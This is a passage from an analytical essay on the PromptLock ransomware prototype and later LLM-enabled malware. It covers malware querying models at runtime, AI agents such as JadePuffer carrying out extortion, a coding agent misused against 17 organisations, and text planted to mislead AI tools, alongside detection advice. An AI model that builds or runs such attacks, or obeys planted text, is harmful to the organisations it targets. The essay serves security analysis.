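His argument that language models cannot "truly think or reason" is less persuasive. An attacker only needs the model to complete the task, and the NYU team's models usually picked suitable files and a suitable form of attack, whether or not they were reasoning in his sense.

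The broadest support for the sceptics comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), the team collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on customers' computers. Most of the rest were demonstrations, security tests, or ordinary malware with an AI company's name attached. The demonstrations included LLM-powered ransomware whose payment address pointed to the first block of the Bitcoin blockchain, which fits PromptLock, though Unit 42 doesn't name it. But the records from customers' computers end in June 2025, two months before the PromptLock samples appeared, so they cannot show whether anyone imitated the prototype. Unit 42 itself warns against dismissing AI-enabled malware as hype.

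Most participants on both sides have something to sell. ESET's own interviewer asked Cherepanov whether ESET products could stop PromptLock, and he replied that robust security products could. Recorded Future ends its criticism of vendor hype by recommending its own malware service. Expel and Palo Alto Networks both sell existing detection methods and conclude that these are enough. NYU has no product to promote, but research groups also benefit from attention. Hutchins gives the example of an academic paper which claimed that AI had powered WannaCry, an attack that took place years before generative AI became available. The publisher eventually withdrew the paper, but executives had already used it to justify spending on security.

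### The unlabelled upload

The NYU team's decision to upload the program to VirusTotal is open to question even if the warning was useful. Raz and colleagues write that they followed strict institutional guidelines, kept all experiments in an isolated environment and never deployed the generated files outside it. Their statements on ethics and disclosure don't mention VirusTotal, where outsiders could get a copy.

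NYU replied that the program was "non-functional outside of the contained lab environment", in an announcement quoted in Slashdot's *First AI-Powered 'Self-Composing' Ransomware Was Actually Just a University Research Project*. This is true in that the program can do very little without its model server, but Splunk's tests showed that someone with a server and some skill could get a working encryption script from it. A beginner could not simply have launched the uploaded program against a victim, but a competent malware developer could have learned from it and perhaps repaired it.

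The team also withheld other material, but this precaution achieved less than it might have because researchers at ESET and Splunk extracted the instructions from the uploaded program. Access to the files was limited, however, since only paying VirusTotal users can search what others have uploaded, according to ESET's threat report.

No outside researcher seems to have published a criticism or defence of the unlabelled upload. Tom's Hardware, quoted by Slashdot, worried that the study would inspire criminals to copy it, and a Slashdot reader dismissed it as "clickbait security research" that served mainly to make its authors look clever. Both objected to the research or its publication, and presumably would have done so even if the team had never used VirusTotal.

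Testing the program against antivirus products was a legitimate reason to upload it, but a good reason for leaving out the label is harder to think of. The team may have worried that a university's name in the file would affect the test, and analysts could not have trusted such a label without checking, because criminals could add one too. But a contact address would have let Cherepanov ask the team. ESET might not have waited for a reply, since it announced the discovery within about a day of finding the files.

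## What the evidence says about the disputed claims

Later evidence, much of it from 2026, bears on three of the disputed claims: that PromptLock was the first of its kind, that malware like it defeats detection, and that criminals would soon use similar malware. Some confident verdicts from 2025 no longer fit this evidence.

### Was it the first?

PromptLock was not the first malware to generate its attack code as it ran. In March 2023, more than two years earlier, the security company HYAS demonstrated a program called BlackMamba. While running, it asked an OpenAI model to write a keylogger, which records what someone types, and executed that code in memory.

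MalTerminal is a closer rival because it could produce ransomware. SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, presented it at a conference in September 2025. The operator chose between ransomware and a reverse shell, which gives an attacker remote control of a machine, and MalTerminal requested the code from OpenAI's GPT-4. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the program contacts OpenAI at an address the company deprecated in early November 2023, so the researchers concluded that it was probably written before then. The address is reasonable evidence of the program's age, although someone could have copied it later from an old tutorial. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so MalTerminal is probably a little younger than BlackMamba.

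SentinelLABS said MalTerminal was probably the earliest LLM-enabled malware found so far, which is true only if published demonstrations like BlackMamba don't count. But MalTerminal may have been a demonstration too. Paganini (2025) reports in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that the researchers found no evidence of real use and thought it might be a proof of concept or a tool for testing defences. They also found accompanying scripts that used GPT to judge whether a file was malicious, which would be more useful to a defender than to a criminal.

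Researchers may still find an older example of AI-powered ransomware. *LABScon25 Replay*, by Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro, describes how SentinelLABS searched a year of VirusTotal files for embedded instructions to a model and for keys, the codes a program uses to identify itself to a commercial model service. They found more than 7,000 files with keys, most of them harmless. PromptLock used its own model server and needed no such key, so the search for keys could have missed an older program of the same design.

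The first LLM-enabled malware known to be used against real victims was PromptSteal, which APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, deployed against Ukraine. Google Threat Intelligence Group identified it in June 2025 and said it was the first malware the group had observed querying a language model in live operations. PromptSteal posed as an image generator. While the victim followed the steps to make a picture, the program used the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to request Windows commands from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It ran the commands without checking them and sent the results to the attackers. The NYU team began its research in late July, so state hackers were using LLM-enabled malware before the prototype existed.

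| Meaning of "first" | Earliest known case |
|---|---|
| Malware that generates attack code with a model as it runs | BlackMamba, March 2023 |
| Program that can generate ransomware with a model | MalTerminal, probably 2023 |
| LLM-enabled malware used against real victims | PromptSteal, June 2025 |
| Ransomware in which a model directs the attack from file search to ransom note | PromptLock, August 2025 |

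ESET's claim that PromptLock was the first AI-powered ransomware holds up if it means the first program to use AI to carry out a whole ransomware attack, which is close to what Raz and colleagues claimed. An older sample with the same degree of automation would disprove this narrow claim. Without the qualification about a whole attack, the claim is harder to defend and depends on what people mean by "AI-powered ransomware", a question that samples can't settle.

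### Does it defeat detection?

Raz said that none of the major vendors' products recognised the file when the team uploaded it. Less than three months later, Ars Technica said all five malware families in Google's table, including PromptLock, were easy to detect. Both statements can be true, because analysts normally have to see a file before writing a signature for it, and hardly anyone outside NYU had seen this one in late August 2025.

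As Cherepanov noted, only the scripts change between runs. The program contains fixed plain-language instructions, according to the security company SonicWall, and these can serve as a signature just as well as ordinary code. The program's main protection had been its newness, which it lost once ESET had a copy.

Conventional malware can also go undetected at first. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) describes EncForge, ransomware that researchers at the cloud security company Sysdig recovered in July 2026. No antivirus product recognised it when they analysed it, even though it has no network functions and so cannot call a model. A clean scan of a new program is therefore poor evidence that a language model helped it evade detection.

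The generated scripts are harder to catch. Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro accept that signatures fail against code that a model writes during the attack. They recommend searching files for embedded instructions and keys instead, and using a small language model to judge whether the instructions look malicious. If malware relies on a key for a commercial service, the provider can disable the malware by revoking the key. eSecurity Planet's *MalTerminal Malware Turns GPT-4 Into a Ransomware Factory* also advises defenders to look for suspicious calls to model services, especially from unknown programs, and to monitor what programs do while they run.

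Most of these defences would work against PromptLock, except revoking a key, since it does not use one.

Other malware is more likely to avoid them. HonestCue, which Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in February 2026, requests source code from Google's Gemini model, compiles it in memory and leaves no copy of the payload on disk. Its embedded instruction looks harmless when read alone, so a search for malicious instructions might miss it. QuietVault, one of the five families in Google's 2025 table, steals access credentials from software developers and uses AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for more. Because those tools have a legitimate reason to contact a model service, one more request is unlikely to stand out.

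Unit 42 concluded in August 2026 that AI changes "how the code is authored, not how it executes", and that existing methods therefore catch it. This fits the malware it found on customers' computers. Most of those samples were versions of FunkSec, ransomware that seems to have been written partly with a model's help, and Unit 42 does not describe any of the five families it found there as calling a model during an attack. Its products blocked every sample that tried to reach a customer. That is reassuring about AI-written malware, but it is little evidence about a program like PromptLock, which calls a model while it runs.

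A fair test would run the prototype many times against several current security products, with its model server connected, and record whether each product stopped it before it damaged any files. Scanning the uploaded program could not show whether a product would stop the attack in time. The result might depend on how many files the model chose.

### Did real attackers follow?

The NYU prototype is malware that calls a model from the victim's machine. In several recent attacks, an AI agent (a model that can use tools and act on the results) carried out the intrusion from the attacker's side, often with ordinary tools. In both cases, a model reads the result of each step and tries again. But an agent doesn't have to leave a program containing instructions on the victim's machine for a defender to find, and criminals' use of agents doesn't show that anyone adopted the prototype's design.

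#### Malware that calls a model

Malware that used a language model during an attack, as the prototype did, was rare in 2025. Of the three families that GTIG had seen in operation by November, two did so, PromptSteal and QuietVault. The third, FruitShell, only contained text meant to mislead AI-based security tools. In September, SentinelLABS had described the use of LLM-enabled malware as "still limited and largely experimental", which was fair at the time.

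HonestCue also looked experimental when GTIG first saw it that September. A single VirusTotal user had uploaded many slightly different samples, and the analysts thought the author might be testing them against antivirus products. The NYU team had uploaded its own program for the same purpose a few weeks earlier.

In their February 2026 report, Google's analysts still saw no revolutionary change from experimental malware of this type. By May they were more worried, and UPI quoted them as saying that malware such as PromptSpy signalled "a shift toward autonomous attack orchestration".

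Unit 42's records from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, too early to show whether that shift reached ordinary companies. Unit 42 found 12 AI-related samples in those records, counting distinct files rather than victims. One of them, a fake recipe app, appeared at more than 50 organisations.

#### Agents that carry out the attack

The evidence that criminals have used agents for extortion is stronger. In August 2025, the same week as ESET's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that a criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them by threatening to publish the data instead of encrypting it. Raz and colleagues had avoided commercial models because of their safeguards, but the criminal used one. The campaign was under way before anyone outside NYU could have learned from the prototype.

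*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes what Sysdig considers the first documented extortion operation that a model ran from beginning to end. The agent, which Sysdig named JadePuffer, broke into a server running Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications. It collected passwords there and then attacked a separate database server, where it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and issued a working fix 31 seconds later. Its scripts also contained comments explaining why it had chosen particular targets, which people seldom write in throwaway code.

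The phrase "from beginning to end" needs some qualification. HSToday's *The 'First' AI-Run Ransomware Attack Still Needed a Human to Begin* reports Clark's later clarification that a person had set up the operation and chosen the victim. Someone had also obtained the database credentials in an earlier break-in and given them to the agent. JadePuffer still went further than the NYU prototype, which cannot break into systems.

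The operation was also poorly set up for extortion. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the records by paying. The payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. But the address is also a live wallet that has received money, and Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled it. Aaron Walton, an analyst at Expel, raised the doubts about the key and the address in Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier*. The same article reported that the agents had stolen data, but Clark found only the agent's own comment that it had backed up the databases before deleting them.

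The operator then fixed the encryption. Within three weeks of the first report, Sysdig had seen the same operator return with EncForge, a conventional program that encrypts about 180 file types and protects the keys so that the attacker can recover them. An agent still delivered it, rewriting its scripts until they worked, in under five and a half minutes. The attack took place on the Langflow server from the first operation. Clark mentions planted text that the agent read and acted on, so the server seems to have been a decoy and the second attack may have harmed nobody.

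Raz and colleagues expected ransomware to shift from finished code to scripts that a model generates during the attack. JadePuffer's operator did the reverse, replacing improvised encryption scripts with finished ransomware, perhaps because victims won't pay unless the encryption works reliably. One operator's choice doesn't establish a trend, but it makes sense because agents are useful for handling unforeseen obstacles, and encrypting files is a routine task that existing software already does well.

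Baciu reports in *3AM Hits European Schools* on a case that the security company Bitdefender investigated in autumn 2026. An affiliate of the 3AM ransomware group broke into the networks of a group of UK schools, mostly using tools that come with Windows. The attacker linked the schools' separate networks so that accounts from one would work in another, a fiddly job that fails if a single detail is wrong.

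Bitdefender inferred the AI's role largely from timing. In nine retries, the attacker tried again 40 to 101 seconds after a failure, whether changing one detail or rewriting the whole command. Moving on to a new task took minutes. Baciu takes this as a sign that a person chose each step and a model handled the retries. The commands also contained mistakes typical of a model working from memory. But Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's machine and could not identify the model or rule out that a person was copying text back and forth. This is decent circumstantial evidence that a model was involved, but much weaker evidence that it acted on its own.

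Bitdefender said the attack was the first case of this kind it had investigated. Woollacott (2026), in *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, quoted only "first case of this kind", which made the claim broader. Coverage of PromptLock had broadened a claim in much the same way.

Attackers have also used AI agents in campaigns that did not involve ransomware or extortion. *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool* (Kapko, 2026) reports that a group the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda used an AI agent built for security testing to compromise 140 targets in 11 days. A campaign of that scale makes it hard to keep calling attackers' use of AI experimental, as many people reasonably did in 2025.

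Walton told Axios in July 2026 that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which require more expertise and computing power. If he is right, the NYU team overestimated how much attackers would value independence from commercial providers, at least for now. But Axios also reported that the hacking abilities of open models were approaching those of the leading commercial ones.

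The agent cases support the NYU team's general prediction that models would take over much of the technical work of extortion. To show that criminals had also adopted the team's design, investigators would need to recover ransomware from a victim's machine and find that it had called a model during the attack. To prove imitation, they would also need to find distinctive instructions shared with the prototype, because APT28 had arrived at the basic idea independently.
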